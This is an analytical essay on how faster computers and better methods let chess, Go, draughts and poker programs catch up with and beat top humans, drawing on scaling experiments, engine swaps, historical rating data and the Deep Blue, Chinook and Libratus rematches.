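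The middle row matters most for a machine that has lost to a champion. Kasparov's rating was a little over 2800, and at that level a tenfold increase in computing power still added more than 300 points. The gains began to flatten severely about 400 points higher. This experiment doesn't rule out that an older program might level off sooner.

Neural networks don't remove the diminishing returns to search. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style chess network for two and a half days on a rented machine with eight graphics cards, for about 43 dollars. Without search, it was rated 1,658. Searching 100 positions per move raised its rating to 2,456, and three further tenfold increases added 469, 189 and 137 points, bringing it to 3,251. Each rating comes from 100 games, so the last two gains are hard to tell apart, but the 469-point gain is clearly larger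 than either.

Braun also trained a network one thirteenth the size on data from the same project. The small network needed 100,000 searches a move to reach 2,873, about what the full network managed with 1,000.

When Braun continued the run, strength levelled off, and Braun expects more training of the same kind to add tens of points, not hundreds. The network was still about 400 points below the highest rating in the Stockfish 13 scale used for comparison. Braun thinks closing that gap would probably require changing the setup, for example by using much larger networks or more search during training. Some of those changes would need more compute, but a team would first have to know which ones to make.

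### Old programs on new computers

Running a new program on an old computer, or an old program on a new one, can separate the program's contribution to playing strength from the computer's. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that did both.

Christiano wanted both tests because newer software can win by being better on any computer or by being better suited to large ones. Running the new program on the old computer measures improvement at the task programmers designed the old program for. Running the old program on the new computer measures that improvement plus the new program's adaptation to its hardware. In an example Christiano invented, the new program beats the old one with 1 per cent of the old computer's power, a hundredfold reduction, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new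 computer's power to match the new one. An estimate based only on modern computers would then greatly exaggerate how much better the software had become. The same distinction affects a losing team that puts its old program on a faster machine. The program may improve less than expected from the extra speed if nobody designed it for so much power.

hippke had already tried the first kind of swap. hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, limited the search of Stockfish 8 to imitate slower and slower computers, and estimated that it would still play at Kasparov's level on a 486-DX4 running at 100 MHz, a desktop processor from 1994. Deep Blue had needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips three years later. hippke put the advantage of modern software at two to three tenfold increases in computing power, or about ten years of hardware progress.

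A year later hippke revised the date. Using measured search speeds instead of general processor ratings, hippke concluded that Stockfish 8 would have needed a home computer from 1997 to play at the champion's level, and that the home-computer programs of the day first reached that level in about 2006. The exact year is uncertain. The same post lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 that could search about 140,000 positions in the 22.5 seconds hippke allowed per move, which by hippke's own results is enough for a rating near 2980. The experiments also gave the program more memory than such machines normally had. Whichever year is right, a good home computer of the mid-1990s seems to have been close to fast enough to play at the champion's level, but lacked the software to do it.

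Deep Blue's team might not have been able to write that software. Christiano points out that some of the knowledge in modern programs comes from enormous numbers of games that large computers played or analysed. Some of Stockfish's apparent advantage in method therefore comes from computing power that its developers used earlier.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke tried the opposite swap, running Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, on a modern computer against Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which shows that hardware wasn't its only problem, but not how much weaker it was. hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish about eight years apart. Version 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power as version 13 to play equally well. Over the same period, a good desktop processor had become about eight times as fast, so the new software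 was worth five doublings of speed and the new hardware three. Working from ratings, hippke attributed 50 to 70 per cent of the progress to software. All these games were very short, and hippke only assumed that longer ones would give the same result.

These swaps show that a chess team that replaced only its computer after eight years would have got less than half of the available improvement. They don't quite answer Christiano's question, because hippke used different programs in the two directions.

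Adding storage or working memory helped even less. According to hippke, tables of solved endings that fill 140 terabytes add about 50 points, and extra working memory for Stockfish adds only a few. Opening books also have a small effect. A network's weights are also a form of memory, and increasing their number helps much more. In Connect Four and Pentago, Neumann and Gros measured a gain of about 350 points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights, provided the networks trained for long enough.

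### Ratings earned against other programs

No human played in any of these experiments, and ratings from games between programs can be misleading. They often exaggerate progress when the programs are closely related. When Stockfish's developers test new versions against old ones, the gap between versions 3 and 13 is 631 points. On an independent list that includes many different programs, the gap is only 379 points, as hippke notes. Jones's networks also played mainly against closely related networks. If their returns were inflated in the same proportion, the true figure would be about 300 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 500, and the machine that scores 25 per cent would need about four times the compute to match its opponent, instead of 2.4 times.

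Both groups of board-game researchers checked for such problems. Jones also rated every network by its games against a single top network, in case circular results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, had distorted the ratings. The returns rose to 600 points, though the opponent was still a related network. Neumann and Gros went further with Connect Four. They rated their networks only against a program that plays the game perfectly, weakened to various degrees by adding randomness. The gain from larger networks was almost the same, so at least that result doesn't depend on testing networks against similar networks.

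The lack of human opponents hardly matters in a small game once a program plays it perfectly. In 9×9 Hex, such a program can't do worse than tie a two-game match against anyone if it plays each colour once. Chess and Go programs have no such guarantee, because nobody knows what perfect play is in those games. The experiments show that more computing power makes a given method stronger against other programs in chess and Go, but they don't measure the gain against people. Historical records are one source of that evidence, and *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) finds that steady gains in those records also required exponential increases in computing power.

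One reader of Christiano's post reported results for KataGo, a Go program built around a neural network, on the Online Go Server, where people play against programs. Running on a single processor core and examining one position per move, KataGo ranks 5 dan there, a strong amateur level, according to the reader. The reader added that older Go programs couldn't reach that rank even on large clusters of computers, and credited the improvement mainly to new hardware that had made neural networks practical. If so, a great deal of computing power in training allowed the program to play people at a strong amateur level on a very modest machine. Like any rating, though, a server rank reflects ordinary play, not resistance to an adversarial strategy.

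## What decades of chess and Go results show

Historical records, unlike the experiments, include games against people. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and for Go programs since 1990. The chess ratings up to 2006 come from games between programs and humans. Later ones come from the World Computer Chess Championship, because by then programs were too strong for human opponents. The researchers calculated Elo ratings for the Go programs from each opponent's rank and the handicap (the extra stones a weaker player gets at the start).

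They then fitted a straight line for each game, with rating on one axis and computing power, in tenfold steps, on the other.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 31 | 104 |
| Measure of computing power | Positions searched per second | Arithmetic operations per second |
| Elo points per tenfold increase | 242 | 246 |
| Variation in ratings that computing power accounts for | 88% | 49% |
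| Typical distance of a program from the line | 180 points | 396 points |
| Computing power worth that distance | 5.6 times | 40 times |

The average slopes are fairly precise, with 95 per cent intervals of about 210 to 275 points in chess and 200 to 295 in Go. Both are close to those measured in experiments on Pentago, Craftax and Starpilot, but this is partly a coincidence, because those experiments varied training compute, while the historical data record how fast a program's computer ran. Counting positions also understates the computing power of a program like AlphaZero, which examines fewer positions and spends more calculation on each.

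### Predicting a single match

Individual programs are often far from the line. If the errors follow a bell curve, about a third of programs are further away than the typical distance in the table. If the line places a chess program level with a champion, the program's expected score could therefore easily be anything from 26 to 74 per cent. In Go, the range is 9 to 91 per cent, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast.

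The line would have greatly overestimated Deep Blue. The 1996 machine searched roughly 100 million positions a second, which corresponds on the line to a rating of about 3010. A machine with that rating should score 4.6 points out of 6 against Kasparov, who was rated 2800, but Deep Blue scored 2.

A better forecast starts from the machine's last result and uses only the slope of the line. Deep Blue's 4–2 loss implies a deficit of 120 rating points. Doubling its speed adds 73, leaving it 47 behind with an expected score of 2.6 out of 6. The extra speed alone should therefore not have made Deep Blue the favourite in the rematch, which it won 3.5–2.5.

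### Computers and methods improved together

Chess programs got better methods over the same decades as they got faster computers, so the 88 per cent and the remaining 12 per cent don't separate the computers' contribution from the programmers'. In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, Ed Felten describes more than 30 years of steady rating gains during which computing capacity and algorithm performance both grew exponentially.

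Suppose, as a made-up example, that a tenfold increase in computing power by itself adds only 120 points, while better methods add 17 points a year. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power of chess programs grew by 38 per cent a year, or tenfold about every seven years. In seven years, better methods would add about another 120 points, so a line fitted to the results would rise by about 240 points per tenfold increase in computing power. The line would fit just as closely as if computing power had produced the whole gain.

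Thompson and colleagues partly allow for this. They credit half or more of the improvement to computing power together with the changes in methods needed to use it. They also argue that more computing power causes better performance, citing engineers' tests and the large sums owners have paid for faster machines. Their argument is convincing, but it doesn't establish how much of a particular gain came from the faster machine.

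In Go, the effect of more computing power is hard to separate from the effect of better methods. In 2006, programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games and spends more of them on the moves that do well. The method makes good use of extra computing power, and in 2008 the creators of the program MoGo ran it on supercomputers. In a line fitted to playing strength and computing power, the resulting strength counts as an effect of the supercomputers, although few people would have had a reason to use one for Go without the new method.

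Earlier writers on chess ran into the same difficulty. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) discusses an estimate by David Levy and Monroe Newborn that a program must run six times faster to search one level deeper. To support a figure of 200 rating points per level, they pointed out that the best programs had gained about that much for each level that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. Together, these figures imply a gain of 257 points per tenfold increase in speed, very close to the 2022 figure. Grace objects that this reasoning implies software hardly improved in those eleven years, which is implausible. In an experiment that changed only search depth, the programmer Ken Thompson had also found that the gain per level shrank above a rating of 2000, and the best programs were rated above 2000 for most of the period.

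Even a single jump in ratings can be hard to attribute to hardware or software. All the progress on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump at the end of 2008, when the association moved some programs to a faster computer and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace could separate the two effects only because other lists jumped at about the same time without changing their hardware, and because the average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points. Overall, Grace estimates that hardware produced about half of the progress in both chess and Go, though the evidence is very noisy.

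Any two quantities that rise for decades will appear related. To reduce this problem, Thompson and colleagues also tested whether larger increases in computing power went with larger increases in rating. In Go, the estimated gain fell only slightly, to 209 rating points per tenfold increase in computing power. In chess it fell to 93, with a margin of error that includes zero. The test is demanding because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. The chess result is also hard to trust because the typical error was 1,767 points, close to the gap between a beginner and a grandmaster, so something may be wrong with the data.

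The engine swaps described earlier avoid the problem by changing one thing at a time. In hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from a computer eight times as fast, while Stockfish 13 was 379 points ahead of Stockfish 3 on equal hardware. If the two gains add up, chess programs improved by about 570 points as computers became eight times as fast. A line through the start and end points would then rise 630 points per tenfold increase in speed, although the faster computer produced about a third of that gain.

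Even a perfect swap would not give one fixed share, because the value of a new method depends on the computer that runs it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much training compute as the Transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much, and the researchers extrapolate to 77 times at the scale of the largest models of 2017. Most other improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

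Researchers often estimate progress in methods by subtracting the expected effect of computing power from the total improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this is the wrong model when new methods work best at large scale. A better method may add nothing until it runs on a big enough computer, so subtraction can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of computing power.

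In chess, new methods can add more strength when computing power is scarce. The Computer Chess Index (2026), a hobbyist project, rates versions of the chess program Stockfish at three time limits. At the shortest, version 18 is 470 points stronger than version 9, released eight years earlier. At the longest, it is only 268 points stronger, perhaps because version 9 already played so well when it had time.

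The historical line suits forecasts about a whole field over ten or twenty years, if methods keep improving as computers do. The swaps are a better guide for a team deciding whether to enter the same program on a faster machine next year, because the line would probably make that team too optimistic.

### The cost of steady gains

On either estimate, steady gains in rating require computing power to multiply. At 242 points per tenfold increase, a team with a $10,000 computer needs a $100,000 one to gain 242 points and a $1 million one to gain 484, unless prices fall. The Elo scale is also logarithmic, though, so each 242-point gain still quadruples the odds of winning. A team that only wants to beat the best human can stop paying for more computing power once it has done so.

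Thompson and colleagues estimate that the cost of computing improved by 51 per cent a year for chess systems and 117 per cent a year for Go systems. Since no price can fall by more than 100 per cent, these figures presumably describe growth in the computing power a dollar buys. If so, a team that never raised its budget could still expect to gain about 43 points a year in chess and 83 in Go, assuming extra computing power kept adding points at the historical rate. Gaining 242 points in chess would take that team between five and six years, or one year if it spent almost seven times as much.

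Whether people pay to win sooner depends on how much they value the win. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of chess hardware peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then fell because people preferred cheaper systems once a machine had beaten the champion. Spending on Go peaked in 2008 with MoGo's supercomputers and again in 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. They roughly estimate that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

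Computer Go attracted little money before AlphaGo. In 2013, Grace found that individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of the leading programs. Go programs still improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades. Machines can therefore win a contest that has no commercial value, but when they win depends on falling chip prices and on people who work on the problem out of interest.

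Volunteers have helped improve Stockfish, a free chess program, by lending computing time for testing. According to its developers, version 17 analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14, released three years earlier, at roughly the same quality. In 2026 they measured a further gain of up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18. But chess has millions of players who want a strong program to study with. A game with few players has no such supply of volunteers, so people could stay ahead of machines in it for decades simply because nobody has built a strong program.

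### Decades to cross the human range

The research group AI Impacts has estimated how long machines took to go from playing like a human beginner to playing like the best humans.

| Game | Beginner level | Top level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1956 to 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 |

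The dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia and warns of discrepancies there. Its evidence for beginner level in 1956 is a television demonstration, and its 1994 date is based on a program that had drawn six games with the world champion before he withdrew through illness. For chess, AI Impacts ends the period in the year the highest machine rating passed the highest human rating. Ending it with Deep Blue's win in 1997 would make it nine years shorter.

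*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) notes that AlphaGo's win over the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017 does not prove that it was the stronger player, so the date when Go programs overtook the best humans has to be inferred. A version announced that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version could win more than 11 per cent of its games against Ke, the October version should win more than half. This assumes that differences in strength add up, which is doubtful for closely related programs, but the assumption would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

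StarCraft, a video game in which players build and command armies in real time, is the least certain case. Korzekwa (2020) dates beginner level to the game's release, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional. Korzekwa labels this superhuman in the table, but the accompanying text supports only a high professional level.

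The choice of games also affects the durations. The list leaves out games that people still win, and including them would lengthen the average. However, a reader of Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* argued that progress in chess was unusually slow, because researchers can study a long history only where progress took a long time. Progress was faster in image recognition, where AI Impacts (2020) found that computers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, although this is a much narrower range than from beginner to champion.

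The same rate of progress can produce both these decades of catching up and the much faster reversals in the best-known rematches. Deep Blue reversed its defeat in 15 months, OpenAI Five in eight, and OpenAI's programming system in about a year. Estimates of the long-run gain in chess range from 38 points a year, in the data of Thompson and colleagues, to Grace's 50. At those rates, a program 2,000 points behind the champion needs 40 to 53 years to catch up, while one that already scores 25 per cent against the champion is only 191 points behind and needs four or five. Deep Blue's 120-point deficit in 1996 equalled about three years of average progress, but IBM was spending far more than an average team.

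Famous matches usually start late in this process, because neither side gains much from a hopeless contest. Levy, a chess master and writer on computer chess, said that before 1977 "there seemed to be no point" in playing a formal challenge match, since no program was good enough. The Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000, avoided this problem by giving its winner a large handicap against strong teenage players. The handicap at which a program could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but in another period it didn't fall for three years. If a program had lost at the start of those three years, its next few rematches would have made it look permanently stuck. Go programs were then still more than 15 years from beating the best professionals.

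## Rematches in chess, draughts and poker

Deep Blue's matches with Kasparov came late in a similar period of improvement. Its designers had already lost to him in 1989 with an earlier machine, Deep Thought. They then published a calculation of how much speed they would need to win, so the later matches also tested that forecast.

### Deep Thought's defeat and the forecast that followed

Deep Thought began as a student project at Carnegie Mellon University. In October 1989, an experimental version with six processors lost both games of an exhibition match against Kasparov in New York. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, write that it could search more than two million positions a second but that its play was rather disappointing. The added processors may even have hurt its play. The four- and six-processor versions had software defects, so the team used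 two processors for a game against the former champion Anatoly Karpov in February 1990. That version reached a drawn position and then blundered. Its designers thought a stable six-processor machine would have been fast enough to avoid the mistake.

After the 1989 match, Hsu told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the world champion would eventually lose to a computer. Campbell called faster technology "an easy way to make progress".

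The team used the same rules of thumb as Levy and Newborn, that each extra *ply* of search (one move by one player) adds about 200 rating points and requires six times the speed. In 1990 the designers were planning a machine more than a thousand times as fast as Deep Thought. They expected it to play about 800 points better, or 500 points above Kasparov's highest rating, and to win "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov told them that such a machine might defeat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He thought the best players could prepare to exploit a machine's special weaknesses.

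Five years later, the designers added Kasparov's preparation to the calculation in *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995). They put the 1989 rating gap at roughly 350 points and guessed that Kasparov had in effect played another 200 points better because he had studied all of Deep Thought's games. Making up 550 points takes nearly three more plies of search, and three plies require 216 times the speed (6 × 6 × 6). Starting from 700,000 positions a second, the machine would need at least 150 million. That starting speed is debatable, since the 1990 article gives two million positions a second for the six-processor version. Starting from that speed, the target would have been about 430 million, more than Deep Blue ever reached.

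The designers also had a reason to doubt that the gains would continue. Ken Thompson had measured shrinking gains when Belle, a chess machine from Bell Laboratories, searched beyond eight plies. But Deep Thought played well above what Thompson's curve predicted for its speed. The 1995 paper suggests that Belle's designers had not built it for greater speed, that later programs searched more selectively, and that deep searches may need different chess knowledge. If any of these explanations is right, the steady gains from faster chips also depended on better methods.

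The table applies the 1995 rule to the speeds that Deep Blue later reached.

| Machine | Positions per second | Forecast lead over a prepared Kasparov | Lead implied by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought, 1989 | 700,000 | −550 (assumed) | Not calculable (0–2) |
| Deep Blue, 1996 | 100 million | About 0 | −120 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | +80 | +58 |

The forecast did well in 1997, but partly by luck. Six games can't measure a lead that precisely, and the 200 points for preparation were a guess. Without those points, the rule would have made the 1996 machine a 200-point favourite. The team also predicted a date that was five years too early.

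### Deep Blue's loss and its win

Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games of their 1996 match, but by then he had found its weaknesses, and he won the last two easily. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, concludes that speed alone had not been enough. Hsu compares the match with one in 1984, when Levy beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0 although the two were of comparable strength. In both matches, Hsu writes, the machine had gaps in its chess knowledge, and its human opponent could learn.

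The team therefore prioritized chess knowledge over speed for the rematch. Each Deep Blue chip was a complete chess machine, with its own move generator, evaluation function and search control. Hsu's revised chip could also generate attacking moves, which helped it skip irrelevant moves near the end of a search, and it could detect positions that were about to repeat. The designers could use software to adjust the weight the chip gave each feature of a position. They had avoided changing the program during the 1996 match, but in 1997 they changed these weights between games.

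They still doubled the machine's speed, but Hsu writes that more software work would have made the system two to four times as fast, and that the team chose to spend the effort on chess knowledge instead. With enough money, IBM could have built a machine more than a hundred times as fast from the same chips. At the historical rate of 242 points per tenfold increase in speed, a fourfold speed-up would add 146 points and a hundredfold one 484. Team members who had planned in 1990 to win mainly by speed evidently no longer thought speed was the best use of their time.

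In early 1997 a hardware bug slowed a single chip to 7 to 14 per cent of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program on a personal computer. This allowed something close to a controlled experiment on the chip's design. The chip won all ten games against two of the top commercial programs, and Hsu calculates, with about 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least 200 points stronger at roughly equal speed. Its design clearly mattered, at least against other programs. But Hsu warns that the chip kept exploiting the same serious weaknesses in its opponents, so the margin is weak evidence of its strength against people.

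Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version of the machine, played the test games against people. It scored better than three to one against the grandmasters working on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s. That put its rating above 2700, among the ten best players in the world. Hsu's account includes no games between the 1996 and 1997 machines, which would have measured the improvement most directly.

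The match scores are a poor measure of how much Deep Blue improved between its two matches with Kasparov. It went from 120 rating points behind him to 58 ahead, a swing of about 180. At the historical rate, doubling the speed accounts for 73 of those points, which leaves a little over 100 for the new chip, the advisers, Kasparov's form and luck. If 40 per cent of games are draws, the standard error on the swing is about 165 points. The 95 per cent interval then runs from a decline of about 140 points to a gain of about 500, so the scores are compatible both with no improvement and with far more than the extra speed could explain.

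If Deep Blue had really been 120 points behind in 1996 and had gained only the 73 points from doubling its speed, it would still have won the rematch about one time in four. Another half-point for Kasparov would have tied the match and cut the apparent swing to 120 points. The Computer History Museum's *Defeating the World Chess Champion* describes two chances he had to get it. He missed an opportunity in the second game, which he lost, and made a simple mistake in the last. Hsu estimates the machine's performance in the match at about 2875 but does not take the number very seriously because it rests on so few games.

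Kasparov's preparation could have mattered as much as any change the designers made to the chip. In 1989 he had Deep Thought's games to study. By Hsu's account, the 1997 machine's only games were the six it played against him, and IBM says the team had developed ways to disguise its strategy. If preparation was worth 200 points, losing it could explain the entire change in results. That probably overstates the effect, because Kasparov had no earlier Deep Blue games to study in 1996 either. He learned about the machine during that match. Learning this way became harder once the designers were adjusting it between games.

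Kasparov complained about the lack of Deep Blue games to study and questioned whether a person had intervened in the second game. Nobody has produced evidence that anyone did. He wanted a third match, but IBM declined and retired the machine, so he never played it after studying its games. According to the Computer History Museum, the next two matches between a computer and a world champion, both with other programs, ended in ties. This suggests that the best machines and the best humans were still close in strength, and that either side could easily have won another match with Deep Blue.

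The improvement since 1989 is much clearer. In under eight years, the designers' machines went from losing easily to competing evenly, and became 100 to 300 times as fast. At the historical rate, that increase in speed would be worth about 480 to 590 rating points, more than the original gap of 350. But that rate also reflects the better methods that usually arrived with faster computers, as they did here.

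### Chinook and its endgame databases

The rematch in draughts, or checkers, was stranger. Schaeffer's program Chinook earned the right to play for the world championship in 1990, and in 1992 it played Marion Tinsley for the title. *Checkers is solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) reports that Tinsley had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. He won four games against Chinook, lost two and drew 33, which implies a gap of only about 18 Elo points. Part of Tinsley's margin came from a gamble by Schaeffer. According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, he set Chinook to play aggressively when it was trailing, and it lost another game and with it the match.

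In the 1994 rematch, the first six games were all draws. Tinsley then withdrew because of ill health, and Chinook took the title by default. Tinsley was diagnosed with pancreatic cancer and died eight months after the match. The six draws are almost no evidence that Chinook had improved. Even if neither player had changed since 1992, when 85 per cent of the games were drawn, the chance of six draws in a row would have been more than a third.

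The title changed hands in 1994 because of illness, so that result should not count as a win for computing power. Chinook soundly beat the top human player in 1996, according to Scientific American, and its developers judge that it was by then much stronger than any human. Machines therefore did reverse their defeat at draughts, but none ever won a match against Tinsley over the board.

Chinook's progress is the clearest example of what memory can do for a game-playing program. An *endgame database* stores the correct result of every position with up to a certain number of pieces. To build one, the program first solves every position with one piece, each of which is a win for the side that has the piece. It then follows the moves from every two-piece position until they lead to a solved position or repeat, which makes the position a draw. It does the same with three pieces, and so on.

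When Chinook's search reaches a position in the database, it can look up the true result instead of estimating it with an evaluation function. The benefit is unusually large in draughts because players must capture whenever they can. Pieces leave the board quickly, so even a search that starts with a fairly full board often reaches solved positions. Chess has no such rule, which may be one reason solved endings add so little to modern chess programs.

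The databases are hard to extend because the number of positions grows so fast with each added piece. There are about 7 million positions with four pieces, 406 billion with eight and 35 trillion with ten. In this range, each extra piece requires roughly ten times as much storage and calculation. The first databases, from 1989, covered four pieces. For the 1994 match, Chinook used part of the eight-piece database.

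The team has given two dates for finishing that database, 1993 in *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, by Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, and 1996 in *Checkers is solved*. The project then stopped because solving the whole game was still too hard. In 2001 the team tried again with much better computers, and calculations that had taken seven years now took a month. By 2005 it had solved all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. A custom compression method packed them into 237 gigabytes, an average of 154 positions per byte.

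Solving draughts took both storage and search. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and the researchers estimate that a database of all of them would take around 10¹⁸ bytes, or a million terabytes, even with excellent compression. Search alone would have meant examining about 10²¹ positions under very optimistic assumptions, which would have taken longer than a lifetime. The researchers needed to examine only about 10¹⁴ because they searched forward from the start only until they reached positions in their database.

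The researchers also saved work by proving only what they needed to. To show that an opening move does not win for Black, a program needs to find just one reply that gives White at least a draw, and can ignore the others. After removing duplicates and irrelevant lines from the roughly 300 three-move openings, the researchers had to solve only 19. In 2007 they announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and they had a strategy with which a program can never lose from the starting position.

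The solution used very little expert knowledge of draughts, though the team used a line of play from the human literature to direct the early search. It also settled part of the question Tinsley's illness had left open, since even he could not have beaten a program that followed the proof.

### Claudico's loss and Libratus's win

Poker gives more reliable results than chess or draughts because opponents can play tens of thousands of hands. Researchers chose heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with four rounds of betting. Each player holds two hidden cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the opponent. "No-limit" means that players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Because some cards are hidden, a program can't just search for the best move. It has to vary its bets and bluff at the right frequency so that the opponent can't work out what it holds.

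In 2015 Tuomas Sandholm's group at Carnegie Mellon entered its program Claudico in a two-week, 80,000-hand match against four leading professionals. The professionals finished $732,713 ahead in play money, as Spice and Watts (2015) report in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*. The university called the result a statistical tie. Poker researchers usually measure winnings in thousandths of a *big blind*, the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. The big blind was $100, according to The Robot Report, so the professionals won about 92 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

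Sandholm insisted that the match was really a draw, at which Doug Polk, one of the professionals, smiled and shook his head, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015). Polk had the better case. Judging by the statistics later published for the 2017 match, a margin of 92 over 80,000 hands is a little under two standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The humans were probably better, by an uncertain amount, and narrowly missing that threshold doesn't show that the two sides were equal.

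In January 2017 the group returned with a new program, Libratus, for a match of 120,000 hands over 20 days. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and beat each of the four professionals. If the hands are independent, the probability of such a result by chance is 0.0002. Between the two matches, the machines gained about 239 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is nearly four standard errors, compared with about one for Deep Blue.

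However, Bjorn Li and Polk, who had won the most against Claudico, were replaced by two other players in 2017. Dong Kim and Jason Les played in both matches. They had almost broken even against Claudico, finishing a combined $10,000 or so behind over 40,000 hands. Part of the swing may therefore reflect the change of players. But the 2017 team also consisted of top specialists, and Libratus beat Kim and Les too, so the new opponents can't explain the whole swing.

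Libratus, the 2017 program, used somewhere between 5 and 25 times as many core hours (one processor core working for an hour) as its predecessor Claudico, depending on the source and on what one counts. The paper *Claudico* (Brown and Sandholm, 2015) gives over one million core hours for the earlier program. Sandholm later put it at two to three million, against around 15 million for Libratus, in TOP500's *Bridges Supercomputer Used to Build AI Model for Beating Humans at Poker*. The supercomputer was also new, 33 times as fast as the old one and with eight and a half times the memory. The paper *Libratus* (Brown and Sandholm) gives a total of 25 million core hours, of which 13 million went on experiments and evaluation, about six million on the program's basic strategy, three million on calculations during play and three million on improving the strategy.

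The designers had also changed the methods. Libratus prepared a rough strategy for the whole game, called the *blueprint*, before the match. The full game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many to examine even once, so the designers reduced it to about 10¹² by grouping similar hands and allowing only certain bet sizes. The program then learned by playing against itself. For each action, it kept a running total, called *regret*, of how much more that action would have won than the program's average choice, and it chose actions with higher regret more often. Over many games, its average strategy approaches one that no opponent can exploit.

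Grouping causes errors, though. If an opponent bets $150 and the blueprint contains only bets of $100 and $200, the program has to treat the bet as one of those. From the third betting round, Libratus avoided this problem by *subgame solving*. It built a much more detailed model of the rest of the hand and calculated a new strategy while the opponent waited. If the opponent then made a bet that was not in the model, Libratus added the bet and calculated again.

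Earlier programs used a simpler version that assumed the opponent would follow the blueprint, and an opponent could exploit that by playing differently. Libratus used a safer calculation for most decisions. For every hand the opponent might hold, it gave an imaginary opponent a choice between playing on against the new strategy and taking the payoff the blueprint predicted. A strategy that makes playing on unattractive for every hand should be about as good as the blueprint or better, whatever the real opponent does. Brown and Sandholm prove that if the estimated payoffs are off by at most Δ, the new strategy can lose at most 2Δ more to a perfect opponent than the best possible strategy for that part of the game.

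They tested the difference on three smaller versions of poker, where they could calculate how much each strategy would lose to a perfect opponent. The table gives these losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand, so lower is better.

| Game | Blueprint only | With unsafe subgame solving | With safe subgame solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, two rounds | 91.3 | 5.5 | 22.6 |
| Large, two rounds | 41.3 | 397 | 9.8 |
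| Three rounds | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

In the large two-round game, the unsafe method made the program almost ten times as easy to exploit, despite the extra calculation during play. A losing poker team could therefore have added more calculation during play and ended up with a worse program. The safe method cut the losses to a quarter or less in every game.

Libratus's third new component repaired its strategy overnight. Each day the program recorded which opening-round bet sizes the professionals used most and how far they were from the sizes in its blueprint. It picked three and calculated responses to them, which it could usually add to its strategy by morning. The professionals also compared notes throughout the match, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Libratus thus used the professionals' search for weaknesses in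 2017 to choose what to improve, whereas in 1996 Kasparov had found Deep Blue's weaknesses faster than its designers could safely repair them.

The designers also tested versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their own program and the strongest of 2016, which gives some idea of what each component contributed. The blueprint alone lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15, so it was no better than the older program. With some unlikely actions removed, it won by 18, still within the margin of error. With subgame solving in its final form, Libratus won by 63, with a margin of 28. Most of its advantage over the older program therefore came from calculating during play. The tests don't cover the overnight repairs, and nobody ran the same comparison against the professionals.

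Sandholm told Communications of the ACM that "much better algorithms" made the difference between the two matches. The tests support that, but the new algorithms needed a lot of computing power. For each game, subgame solving used 50 nodes of the supercomputer and 14 of the 28 cores on each node. Running Claudico for longer would not have produced the same result, and the new method would have been much less useful on a small computer.

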